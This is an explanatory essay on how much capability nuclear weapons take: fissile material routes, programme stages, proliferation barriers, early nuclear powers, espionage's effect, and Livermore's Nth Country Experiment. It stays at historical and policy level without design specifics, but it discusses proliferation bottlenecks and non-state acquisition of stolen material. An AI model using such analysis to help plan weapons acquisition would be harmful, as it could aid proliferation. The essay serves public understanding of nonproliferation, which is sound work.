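# How much technical capability it takes to build a nuclear weapon, and how that has changed

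## What has to be done to build a nuclear weapon?

A nuclear weapon is an explosive device that gets its energy from the nuclei of atoms, either by splitting heavy nuclei (fission) or by using a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light ones. The United States tested the first one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki a few weeks later. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that these states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States held almost 86 per cent of them.

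The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) recognises the first five of these as nuclear-weapon states, and its other members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Israel has never officially acknowledged its arsenal. The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026) cites an estimate of about 90 warheads from the Nuclear Notebook, a regular survey in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. South Africa also built a few weapons and later destroyed them.

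### Fission and fissile material

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus can split in two, releasing energy and one or more new neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split further nuclei, the process keeps itself going as a chain reaction. A power reactor holds the reaction at a steady rate and turns the heat into electricity. A weapon releases the energy all at once, according to *Fissile Material Basics* from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER).

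Very few substances can sustain such a reaction in a weapon. These are called fissile materials, and in practice they are highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, which a US Department of Energy fact sheet identifies as the main nuclear materials in warheads. A weapon needs a minimum amount of fissile material, because with less, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 background paper from the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, contrasts this with chemical weapons, whose lethality rises roughly with the amount of agent. A state that made half the nerve agent it wanted would still have a chemical weapon, but it could not build a bomb with half the fissile material one requires.

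Fissile material does not occur naturally in a form that a weapon can use. Uranium is fairly common, about 500 times more so than gold according to *What is Uranium?* (2023) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities worldwide. But only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the useful isotope, uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Isotopes are forms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons. They behave alike in chemical reactions, so separating them depends on a very slight difference in mass. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. The usual method today passes uranium, as a gas, repeatedly through fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges, and each pass raises the share slightly.

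The IAEA draws the line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at 20 per cent uranium-235. Most commercial reactors run on fuel below 5 per cent, but the same basic technology can enrich uranium beyond 20 per cent. The IAEA's *Inspecting the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* explains that plants like the one at Almelo in the Netherlands, which is licensed to enrich to at most 6 per cent, are inspected because the same kind of technology can also produce material for weapons.

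The other route uses plutonium, an element that hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and the operator then has to extract it chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, updated 2024), an explainer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, rates this step as easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements and can be separated chemically. Matthew Zerphy, a nuclear engineer at Penn State, told Live Science's *Why is it still so hard to make nuclear weapons?* that plutonium is the trickier of the two. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the explainer compares only the separation steps while Zerphy considers the whole path. A state must first run a reactor, and the used fuel is so radioactive that people can work on it only remotely,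 behind heavy shielding.

### The stages of a programme

Building a nuclear weapon involves four stages: obtaining the fissile material, designing a device, making and assembling it, and making it deliverable. The Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001), an excerpt from a 1998 guide, lists five steps, and the six proliferation experts in McClatchy News' *How difficult is building a nuclear weapon?* (2025) describe three, but the content is much the same. "Weaponisation" usually means turning fissile material into a working explosive device, which covers the second and third stages. Some authors, including the Carnegie Endowment, use the word only for the final assembly into a deliverable weapon, so two published estimates of how long weaponisation takes may cover different work.

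Obtaining fissile material is the stage that requires large plants. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists told Live Science that it "requires considerable industrial capacity". A state on the uranium route needs ore, a conversion plant and an enrichment plant, while one on the plutonium route needs a reactor, reactor fuel and a reprocessing plant. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that even a small reactor with a primitive reprocessing facility would require a modest technological base and hundreds of millions of dollars. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, told McClatchy News that experts widely regard this stage as the hardest. That judgement goes back decades, though newer enrichment technology has made it somewhat less certain. The often-quoted "breakout time" of a state such as Iran is the estimated time it would need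 to produce enough fissile material for one weapon, not including weaponisation.

A small expert team can design a nuclear weapon. The Carnegie Endowment considers most contemporary states capable of producing a blueprint for an early type of atomic bomb. The Office of Technology Assessment found that first-generation weapons do not require high-performance computers, and it concluded that strict limits on computer exports would matter little compared with limits on the technology for producing fissile material. The Carnegie Endowment expects that building a reliable device that a military would accept would also take a technical team with special facilities and financial backing.

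Experts disagree about how hard it is to make and assemble the weapon. The work takes specialists from several trades and well-equipped workshops, but nothing on the scale of an enrichment plant. Sharon Squassoni of George Washington University told McClatchy News that nobody regards design secrecy as an obstacle anymore, and she cited an estimate of about six months for the simplest kind of device. The Office of Technology Assessment, however, judged that even the easier designs pose significant technical challenges. In one actual case, Iraq worked for several years on the non-nuclear parts of a weapon, suffered considerable setbacks, and according to the Carnegie Endowment had still not succeeded when the Gulf War began in 1991. One troubled programme can't settle how long a competent one would take, but it is a reason to treat six months as an estimate for a team that makes few mistakes.

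The last stage, preparing the weapon for delivery, varies most. Fuhrmann estimates that preparing a bomb for delivery by aircraft takes 6 to 12 months once a state has enough fissile material. Delivery by ballistic missile is much harder. The warhead has to be small enough to fit and tough enough to survive launch, extreme altitude and re-entry into the atmosphere, and Nicholas Miller of Dartmouth College told McClatchy News that smaller warheads take several years. Missile development also requires large industry again, and it can go badly even for established nuclear powers. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia's newest heavy intercontinental missile is more than eight years behind schedule, with more failed test launches than successful ones, and that its American counterpart is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost. Both missiles are far more ambitious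 than a new nuclear state would need.

A government can work on several stages at once, so a programme can take less time than its stages added together. States that have acquired nuclear weapons took about 10 years on average, according to Miller. That average excludes states that tried and gave up, and it would presumably be longer if they could be counted.

### Five kinds of barrier

The stages describe the order of the work. A programme can get stuck at any of them, and the reasons fall into five kinds.

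- Explicit knowledge: what people can write down and pass on in documents, from textbook physics to engineering drawings. Much of the physics has been public for decades. Much of the detailed design information remains secret, in the United States under a legal category called Restricted Data, which covers most such information from the moment someone creates it.
- Tacit knowledge: skill and judgement that people gain by practice or from colleagues, and that documents convey poorly or not at all.
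- Material: the fissile material itself, whether a state makes it or gets it from elsewhere.
- Industrial equipment: the plants, machines and specialised components for producing fissile material and for building a device.
- Organisation under the risk of detection: the ability to pay for, staff and coordinate the work over years, while inspectors, intelligence agencies and rival states look for signs of it.

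These barriers are treated separately because different things lower them. A library, a leaked document or an AI model can supply explicit knowledge, while hiring an experienced person brings in knowledge gained through experience. Soon after the Soviet collapse, the Office of Technology Assessment thought that veterans of the Soviet weapons programme could speed up another country's effort considerably, chiefly by steering it away from designs that would not work. A state still needs fissile material however much it knows, although knowing more may help it waste less time and money in producing it.

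A state that builds its own enrichment plant needs equipment to produce its material, but anyone who obtains material that someone else has made does not need that equipment. Material is subject to accounting and inspection, and equipment to export controls, chiefly the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states that has published common rules since 1978. Its lists cover equipment made specially for nuclear plants and "dual-use" items, which also have ordinary industrial purposes. The Office of Technology Assessment found that much of the production equipment for weaponisation was dual-use and widely available, whereas most enrichment equipment was specialised and difficult to buy or build. Miller says that enrichment or reprocessing technology has become steadily harder to obtain since the 1970s.

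Part of the organisational barrier is the difficulty of managing any large project, which secrecy makes much worse. IAEA inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms says they deter diversion "through the risk of early detection", but also that absolute assurance is impossible. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a programme is most likely to be discovered through its production of fissile material, yet inspectors and Western intelligence agencies missed a large part of Iraq's programme before 1991.

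Discovery can lead to attack. Iran's enrichment programme suffered cyberattacks and then, in June 2025, American air strikes. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but according to early US intelligence assessments reported by McClatchy News, they had delayed it by a few months. The United States and Israel fought a further war against Iran in 2026. A government considering a weapons programme therefore has to ask whether it can protect its plants as well as build them.

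### Why the threshold differs

The technical capability needed to build a nuclear weapon depends on what the builder wants and what the builder already has.

A crude device is a nuclear explosive without the reliability, safety or compactness that a military would require. A deliverable weapon is reliable, and an aircraft or missile can carry it. Developing one takes more engineering, and the Office of Technology Assessment says that preparing a warhead for reliable missile delivery or a long shelf-life could significantly increase the development effort. An arsenal requires still more, because the state has to keep producing, maintaining and replacing weapons and facilities for decades. Israel's reactor at Dimona, for example, began operating in the 1960s with a design life of about 40 years. The National reports that it will need a replacement, and that Israel's position outside the NPT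 may make it hard to buy one abroad.

Ambition and secrecy also raise the cost. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1993 that the cheapest way to build one bomb a year, working openly and without international controls, would cost about $200 million. It estimated that a larger, secret programme could cost 10 to 50 times as much, with no assurance of success. Iraq spent many billions of dollars, 10 to 20 times the minimum, because it pursued several enrichment technologies at once, built duplicates of some facilities, hid them, and wanted more than one or two bombs.

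A rich industrial state can afford most of this. Several such states already have reactors, a chemical industry and trained engineers, and some have enrichment or reprocessing plants. Analysts call this nuclear latency, meaning that the state has the technology to build a weapon if it decides to. A state can also hold fissile material without having a weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists lists Iran among countries with fissile material for weapons purposes, a description Iran rejects, but Kristensen and Korda do not count Iran among the nuclear-armed states.

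A poor state has to import or improvise much of what a rich one can order from its own factories, and in 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that few countries of concern could match Iraq's spending. But national wealth is a weak predictor of which states acquire nuclear weapons, since Pakistan and North Korea are both among the nine that have them. Outside help is part of the explanation. The Union of Concerned Scientists points to the illicit transfer of enrichment technology from Pakistan to North Korea and Iran.

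A non-state group would have no use for missile warheads or a long shelf-life, so a crude device would be enough and weaponisation would be less demanding. It would still need fissile material. A group without territory could hardly build an enrichment plant and run it unnoticed for years, so it would depend on material that a state had already produced. How hard it is for such a group to build a weapon therefore depends a good deal on how well governments guard their stocks. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that each state is responsible for protecting its own material against theft, and that the IAEA helps when a government asks but has no legal authority over how the material is guarded.

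## What did the first five nuclear powers need, and did it get easier?

The United States had the world's largest industrial economy when it built the first atomic bombs, but no proof beforehand that they would work. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China followed between 1949 and 1964. All four were poorer, but they began their main efforts knowing that a bomb was possible and had varying amounts of outside help. If knowledge were the main obstacle, the job should have been much easier for them.

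### Where the Manhattan Project spent its money

The Manhattan Project, which the United States ran with British and Canadian partners, had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* converts this to about $21.6 billion in 1996 prices, somewhat less than the country spent on small arms during World War II and about a third of what it spent on tanks. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the project lasted three and a half years.

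The usual figure for the Manhattan Project's workforce is about 125,000, but that counts only the people on the payroll at the peak in mid-1944. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Alex Wellerstein (2013) used the project's personnel report to count roughly 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Turnover was high, averaging 20 per cent a month among construction workers at Hanford, in Washington State. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or one American in 250. This figure is approximate because he had to assume an average turnover rate and some people may have been hired twice. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, employed a couple of thousand people at most.

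Most of the money also went on producing enriched uranium and plutonium. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, took 63 per cent. Hanford, where reactors made plutonium, took 21 per cent, and Los Alamos took 4 per cent. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein finds that nearly three quarters of the total went on plant rather than operations. He concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research.

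Spending is an imperfect guide to difficulty, though. The United States did not know which way of making fissile material would work, so it built plants for three methods of enriching uranium as well as reactors for plutonium. Two of the enrichment plants cost about half a billion dollars each. A country that knew in advance which method to choose could have saved a good part of that money. Even a cheap stage may require skills that very few people have. Los Alamos cost little because it was small, but its staff included some of the best physicists alive. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, told Congress in 1945 that scientists had been essential to making the bomb but could not have made it alone.

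Germany shows both halves of that remark. It had able physicists but never came near an industrial programme, and Wellerstein thinks this mattered far more than any gap in their understanding. The historian David Holloway, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), cites an estimate that the whole German project employed about 1,000 people. But Holloway also describes a gap in theory that may have helped to keep the project small. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need far less fissile material than people had supposed. Their result led to the British report that persuaded Churchill to go ahead, and American scientists received the report too. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, named a very small sum when the armaments minister asked him in 1942 what resources he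 needed. In August 1945 he was still unclear about how much fissile material a bomb required, and historians disagree about whether he had failed to see the answer or had not wanted to look for it. Either way, the German government never received a calculation that might have justified building the plants.

### Forecasting the Soviet bomb

Gordin shows that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave three different estimates between September and November 1945 of how long another country would need to build a bomb. In September he told the War Department it would take up to ten years. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how far it was willing to ignore secrecy. In November he told the Senate that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20, if it worked in complete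 secrecy. He is often quoted as predicting simply that the Soviet Union would need twenty years.

Several physicists expected a Soviet bomb sooner. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that it might take six years. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that any of several determined countries could build a bomb in about five, an estimate that Time's *Striking Twelve* later listed among the remarkably accurate ones. Other predictions were much less accurate. Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1970, and according to War on the Rocks, President Truman thought it would never match the American achievement.

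The new Central Intelligence Agency had to produce the official estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Donald Steury, 2005) traces its estimates from October 1946, when it expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years its analysts became more precise and moved towards 1953. On 24 August 1949 they repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable time. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later, four years after Hiroshima.

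The forecasters disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what was hard. Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war thought them quite capable of solving the physics, which they saw as the main difficulty. Groves, an engineer, agreed that Soviet scientists could solve it within a few years, but he doubted that Soviet industry could build the plants. He also knew, as almost no other forecaster did, that an Anglo-American trust he directed controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. This is why the people with the most secret information tended to give the longest estimates.

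Institutional interests also influenced the forecasts. The Air Force, which would carry the bombs, favoured an early date, while the Navy favoured a late one. Few forecasters specified which milestone they meant, so "five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. Gordin points out that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949.

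The CIA's error came from trusting one kind of evidence. Its analysts took the American timetable as their model and estimated Soviet uranium reserves from pre-war geological surveys, which showed very little. But in 1946 and 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union large amounts of a purified metal used in making uranium. The works was producing about 30 tons of it a month, when total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Analysts calculated from these shipments that the Soviet Union might be producing far more uranium than its known reserves allowed. They concluded that the reserves could not support such a programme, rather than that they had underestimated them.

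Groves was right about the obstacles. Gordin finds that the shortage of uranium, damaged heavy industry and the needs of civilians delayed the Soviet Union most. But Groves had not allowed for how much Stalin would sacrifice to overcome them, so the physicists came closer to the right date even though they had paid less attention to these obstacles. In January 1946 Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, to spare no expense, although the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. Holloway cites official figures for 1951 that show more than 600,000 people involved. About half of them were looking for uranium or mining it, mostly in Eastern Europe, and a review of Holloway's history of the programme in The New York Review of Books mentions prison labour in the mines of Central Asia.

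The Soviet leadership had expected the bomb sooner. Kurchatov's first target was 1947, which was too optimistic by about two years, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who supervised the work, had to tell Stalin that they would miss it. Most American forecasts were further off and predicted a Soviet bomb too late.

### How much time did espionage save?

A British agent leaked the July 1941 report that concluded a bomb was feasible, and it reached Moscow that October. Nothing happened for almost a year. German armies were advancing on Moscow, and Beria suspected that the information was a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, and it stayed small. In May 1945, after months of reports from Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only 400 more people for the main laboratory. Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority two weeks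 after Hiroshima.

From then on the stolen material was useful. Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, along with facts about plutonium that Soviet physicists could not yet measure because they had no samples. The first Soviet bomb copied the American design. Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that they did this because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

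In the museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), the historian John Earl Haynes argues that espionage helped the Soviet bomb project a great deal. He says Soviet physicists already understood the theory, but espionage gave them the engineering, including which approaches had failed. They could also check reports from three sources at Los Alamos, a senior physicist, a junior physicist and a machinist, against one another. Haynes concludes that the Soviet Union built its bomb at a fraction of the American cost, time and manpower. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history on the US Department of Energy's site, also says the spies' information helped speed the Soviet work, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates that it saved about two years.

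The claim that espionage let the Soviet Union manage with a fraction of the people is difficult to accept. The Soviet figure of 600,000 is well above the American peak of 125,000, and also above Wellerstein's total of 485,000 for the whole war. The comparison isn't exact, since by 1951 the Soviet Union was building an arsenal and not just a first bomb. Like the United States, the Soviet Union also paid for several approaches at once, working on both plutonium and enriched uranium.

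Holloway thinks the Soviet programme would have gone more slowly without the spies, but he gives no figure, and he stresses that the country had a strong community of physicists who could use what it stole. In replies to readers of *Why spy?* (2015), Wellerstein says the time saved is very hard to quantify because Soviet scientists redid all the work themselves. They did not entirely trust the stolen material, and secrecy made it awkward to use. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. According to an account by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition by suggesting promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, which the physicists then investigated independently.

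Espionage also helped least with the slowest part of the programme, producing fissile material. The spies supplied some information about it, but in Wellerstein's view Soviet engineers had to work out most of it themselves. They shut down their first plutonium production reactor for a year because of technical problems, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If the physicists could have completed their own design while the engineers were still struggling with the reactor, some of the time Fuchs saved them would not have brought the test forward.

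A saving of a year or two is therefore plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a much larger one. For comparison, Khariton recalled that finding a hidden stock of uranium in Germany in 1945 saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

### Did each successor have it easier?

The time from decision to first test did not fall as more states built the bomb.

| State | Decision and first test | Time taken | Outside help | Industrial base at the start |
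|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 to July 1945 | About 3.5 years | British and Canadian partners, refugee scientists | Largest in the world, undamaged by war |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 to August 1949 | 4 years (7 from the first order for research) | Espionage, German specialists, uranium from Eastern Europe | Large heavy industry, badly damaged |
| Britain | January 1947 to October 1952 | Nearly 6 years | Wartime experience inside the Manhattan Project | Advanced, but short of money and materials |
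| France | December 1954 to February 1960 | About 5 years | Little direct help; a few scientists with wartime experience in Canada | Advanced, with a civil nuclear programme under way |
| China | January 1955 to October 1964 | Nearly 10 years | Soviet training and equipment until 1960 | Mostly agricultural, with little heavy industry |

These durations depend heavily on where one starts counting. Churchill's government first decided to build a bomb in 1941, and counting from then makes the British effort eleven years long. A French prime minister formally ordered a test only in 1958, less than two years before it took place, but French engineers had already been preparing for years. If one counts from the start of serious work, Gordin is right that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did.

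That doesn't prove that the task stayed equally hard. The United States spent heavily to move fast, building several kinds of plant at once during a world war. A country that takes six years with a much smaller effort may have had the easier job. Duration also depends on how much a government wants the bomb, and neither Britain nor France gave it the priority that Stalin did. The times show only that the later states did not turn whatever knowledge they gained into a faster programme.

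British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and other sites, so in 1947 they knew more about how to build a bomb than any others outside the United States. Fuchs was by then a senior scientist in the British programme. But Congress had ended most nuclear cooperation in 1946, so Britain had to build its own reactors and reprocessing plant. Britain took nearly two years longer to get from the decision to build a bomb to a first test than the Soviet Union had under Stalin. It had better information and a less damaged economy, but far fewer people.

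### What kind of knowledge helped?

All four successors knew that a bomb could work. Steury calls this an "incalculable advantage" for the Soviet Union, and in the late 1940s many American scientists argued that it had been the only real secret and that Hiroshima had given it away. The knowledge was probably most valuable politically, because no later government had to risk a fortune on an idea that might fail, as Roosevelt had. Heisenberg's reaction to Hiroshima shows how much doubt there had been. Interned in England at the time, he didn't believe the first BBC report that the bomb was atomic, and accepted it only after a later bulletin that evening.

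Knowing which methods had worked also mattered. Britain and France made their first bombs with plutonium, and China with enriched uranium, so none had to pay for every route before its first test. The Soviet Union had the same knowledge but pursued both routes anyway, because Stalin cared more about speed than cost.

Much of the help that published science gave to bomb programmes came before 1945. In 1939 and 1940 Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich published papers on nuclear chain reactions. A journal article by Peierls then helped them calculate how much uranium a bomb would need, as it had helped Frisch and Peierls. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, a later study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, reconstructed much of the early Soviet effort from ordinary Soviet scientific periodicals. In August 1945 the US government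 published an official account, the Smyth Report. It explained the physics at length because physicists in many countries already knew most of it, but left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the plants. A capable team could therefore learn from published science what it had to build. In the 1960s an American exercise, the Nth Country Experiment, tested how much further such a team could get in designing a bomb.

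Stolen information was valuable because it covered some of what the Smyth Report omitted. Groves and other well-informed generals never claimed that secrecy could keep the bomb from other countries for ever. As Wellerstein reconstructs their view, secrecy would force a rival to spend time and money laboriously reinventing the industrial know-how. The Soviet case modestly supports this view. Spying shortened the work, but the Soviets still had to learn most of the know-how for their plants through practice.

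The effect of better general industry is harder to isolate, because the five countries started from different positions and each did the job only once, but the Soviet case gives some idea of it. The Soviet Union did not have to create the whole supply chain for its uranium plants, because it had taken control of the Bitterfeld region, which had an advanced chemical industry. The United States and its allies understood the value of such capacity and from 1946 restricted exports of equipment that might help produce uranium. The CIA's confidence in those restrictions was one reason it moved its forecast back to 1953.

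China had the weakest industry of the five and, for a time, the most direct help. Soviet specialists trained Chinese scientists and supplied much of the equipment for an enrichment plant, then left in 1960 after the two governments fell out. Chinese engineers finished the plant and tested a bomb in October 1964. China was poor and had just been through a famine, which suggests that by the 1960s a state could build a bomb without being rich. It still needed a government that could concentrate scarce engineers and materials on one project for a decade, and China also needed the Soviet design and much of the equipment for its enrichment plant.

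## Can competent outsiders design a weapon from published sources?

When China tested a bomb in October 1964 and became the fifth nuclear power, American officials were already asking which countries would be next, a question they called the "Nth country problem". That spring, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, had begun a secret exercise called the Nth Country Experiment to see whether a country without access to secrets could design a bomb. It is still the closest thing to a controlled test of that question.

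### The Nth Country Experiment

The laboratory wanted capable physicists who knew nothing about weapon design. Records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, show that it picked two men with new doctorates, David Dobson from Berkeley and David Pipkorn from the University of Illinois. Robert Selden from the University of Wisconsin joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. They had to produce a "credible" design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosion, a term the rules did not define. A small number of the weapons should be enough to significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations.

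The physicists could use only published literature and unclassified technical help, including computer time. A committee at the laboratory followed their work, but they could communicate with it only in writing. James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the final report, later explained that this rule was meant to keep experts from inadvertently giving away information through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

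According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when the team wanted to test something, they described the test in writing and an intermediary passed the description to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. This kept casual hints out of the experiment, but it also made the team's task easier than a real country's. A country would have to carry out its own tests, and some of them would fail or give misleading results.

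The team played the part of a small state that could afford only one kind of fissile material. They chose plutonium, and with it the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States had used in 1945. They knew they could have finished the other type much sooner, but they thought the harder one had more potential for later development and found it a more appealing problem. Two Livermore scientists who reviewed the design, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, remarked that this was a logical choice for a scientist but that a government might care more about quick results. The time the team took may therefore overstate the time needed for the easier design.

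The laboratory had planned for one year because the first two recruits had one-year appointments. The team had a first complete design at the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966. In April 1967 they held a "hypothetical test", presenting the design as ready to explode, though nobody built or exploded anything. They had worked part-time, for a total of three person-years. They believed their design was credible without a real test, but wrote that they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb, which uses fission to set off fusion, without testing.

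For months afterwards Dobson and Selden gave classified briefings, in the style of a television news programme, to audiences including the CIA, the State Department and Los Alamos. Nobody told them whether the design would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore. Dobson told journalists decades later that Frank then took them aside and said it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

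### Three person-years against $60 million

An appendix to the final report estimates what the imaginary country would spend to make its plutonium, which it identifies as the major expense of the weapon. A production reactor and its processing plants would cost about $60 million to build. They would cost about $10 million a year to run, covering uranium and the salaries of several hundred people.

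If "several hundred" means 300, the plants would use a hundred times as much labour in each year of operation as the whole design had taken. Those 300 salaries had to fit within $10 million, so they can't have averaged more than about $33,000. At that rate, the three person-years spent on the design would have cost roughly $100,000, about one six-hundredth of the cost of building the plants. Even if the team's computing and technical support had cost ten times as much as its salaries, the design would have cost less than 2 per cent as much as building the plants.

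The estimate for the plants looks reasonable. American consumer prices rose a little more than fourfold between 1967 and 1993, so $60 million in 1967 was equivalent to about $260 million in 1993. That is close to the $200 million that the Office of Technology Assessment gave in 1993 as the minimum cost of making one bomb a year.

The Manhattan Project's spending followed the same pattern, but the staff of Los Alamos had to develop and build real bombs, while the Nth Country team only had to produce a design. The team assumed that their country already had the laboratories and workshops to build five to ten weapons a year from it. The ratio of 600 to one therefore compares a paper design with the plants for fissile material, and leaves out most of the work of weaponisation.

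### What did "credible" mean?

Popular accounts have drawn strong conclusions from the experiment. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced Stober (2003), *No Experience Necessary*, by saying that three postdoctoral researchers with no nuclear knowledge could design a working bomb. *Nautilus* concluded that any country with access to a library, machined metal and electronics could do the same.

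However, when someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested that they could not. The laboratory hired selectively, especially for postdoctoral positions, and he placed all three recruits in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. They also had a weapons laboratory's computers for their calculations. A poor country in 1964 might have struggled to find comparable physicists or computers.

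People outside the government also cannot check how well the isolation worked. The three men worked inside a weapons laboratory, and in an appendix they listed "possible security leaks" they had noticed there and in published literature. The Department of Energy has blacked out what those leaks were.

Most of Eby and Germain's review of the design is also missing. *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) collects the few sentences that survive. In them, Eby and Germain wrote that Livermore's own calculations, made with computer codes the team did not have, disagreed with two of the team's numbers. They also wrote that the team did not explain some of its conclusions and had little firm information on a basic property of its design. They judged confidence in the expected explosive power "unwarranted" and mentioned another reason for a more conservative prediction.

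Wellerstein found no evidence that the design was a success, apart from Frank's remark as Dobson remembered it. He pointed out that "the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima" covers a wide range. His hunch was that the bomb would have been much less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, if it had exploded at all, because three young physicists would lack some of the necessary skills. He thought three more experienced physicists who knew some engineering and chemistry might have done better.

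Records published since then weaken part of this argument, because Dobson's memory is no longer the only sign that Livermore thought well of the result. According to the 2025 release, Frank told audiences at the time that two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the team had used only unclassified sources, and the experiment was a success. A State Department notice of a briefing also calls the design "workable". But the notice probably repeats what the laboratory had told the department, and Frank was describing his own laboratory's experiment. His reasons for calling it a success are still secret.

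The two views can be reconciled, since Livermore may have expected the bomb to produce a large explosion while doubting that it would produce the one its designers predicted. That difference matters to a government that wants to deter its neighbours. American and Soviet designers learned to trust their predictions by comparing them with the results of many test explosions. Dobson and Selden had no such record and had to wait for a Livermore veteran to tell them how they had done. An actual Nth country would have nobody to ask, so it would have to either test the weapon, which would reveal the programme, or rely on a weapon it could not be sure of.

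The experiment is good evidence that by 1967 a few very able physicists could produce a detailed and plausible design from published science. It is much weaker evidence that they could have known the design would work, and it provides no evidence about whether they could have built it. Frank himself told his audiences that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer than documents.

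### How much did the United States publish?

The team said it had two advantages over the scientists of wartime Los Alamos. It knew a bomb was possible, and it could read two decades of research published since 1945. Much of that research came from the US government.

The Smyth Report, the official account of the Manhattan Project, came out three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Its author, the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, argued in the introduction that citizens needed to be informed to decide nuclear policy wisely. General Groves had a different reason for publishing it, according to his biographer Stan Norris in a reply to Wellerstein (2012), *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*. He wanted a clear line between what his former staff could and could not say, because without one, thousands of people returning to civilian life might have said too much. Groves also had more scientists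 named in the report because he feared that those who felt left out would reveal secrets while claiming credit.

According to Smyth's correspondence from 1945, the censors cut the work on designing the bomb, apart from a general statement of the problem. Groves also removed the metallurgy and much of the chemistry because an average scientist could hardly do such work without supplies he would not be able to get. Smyth admitted that he was not sure how to apply this rule. A government that did obtain the supplies would have found these subjects the most useful part, even though Groves's reasoning would seem to make them safer to publish, since few readers could use them. The published report has only two paragraphs on the plutonium plants at Hanford, and for years Smyth received angry letters from chemists and metallurgists who had been left out.

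Von Hippel says in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that other countries interested in nuclear weapons found the Smyth Report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. Nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania started doing so within months, in what amounted to an earlier and less formal Nth Country Experiment. Wellerstein (2012) tells their story in *A tale of openness and secrecy*. All nine had worked on radar during the war and none on the bomb. In the autumn of 1945 they gave one another seminars based on the Smyth Report and pre-war physics journals, then turned their notes into a book to show that scientific secrecy was futile.

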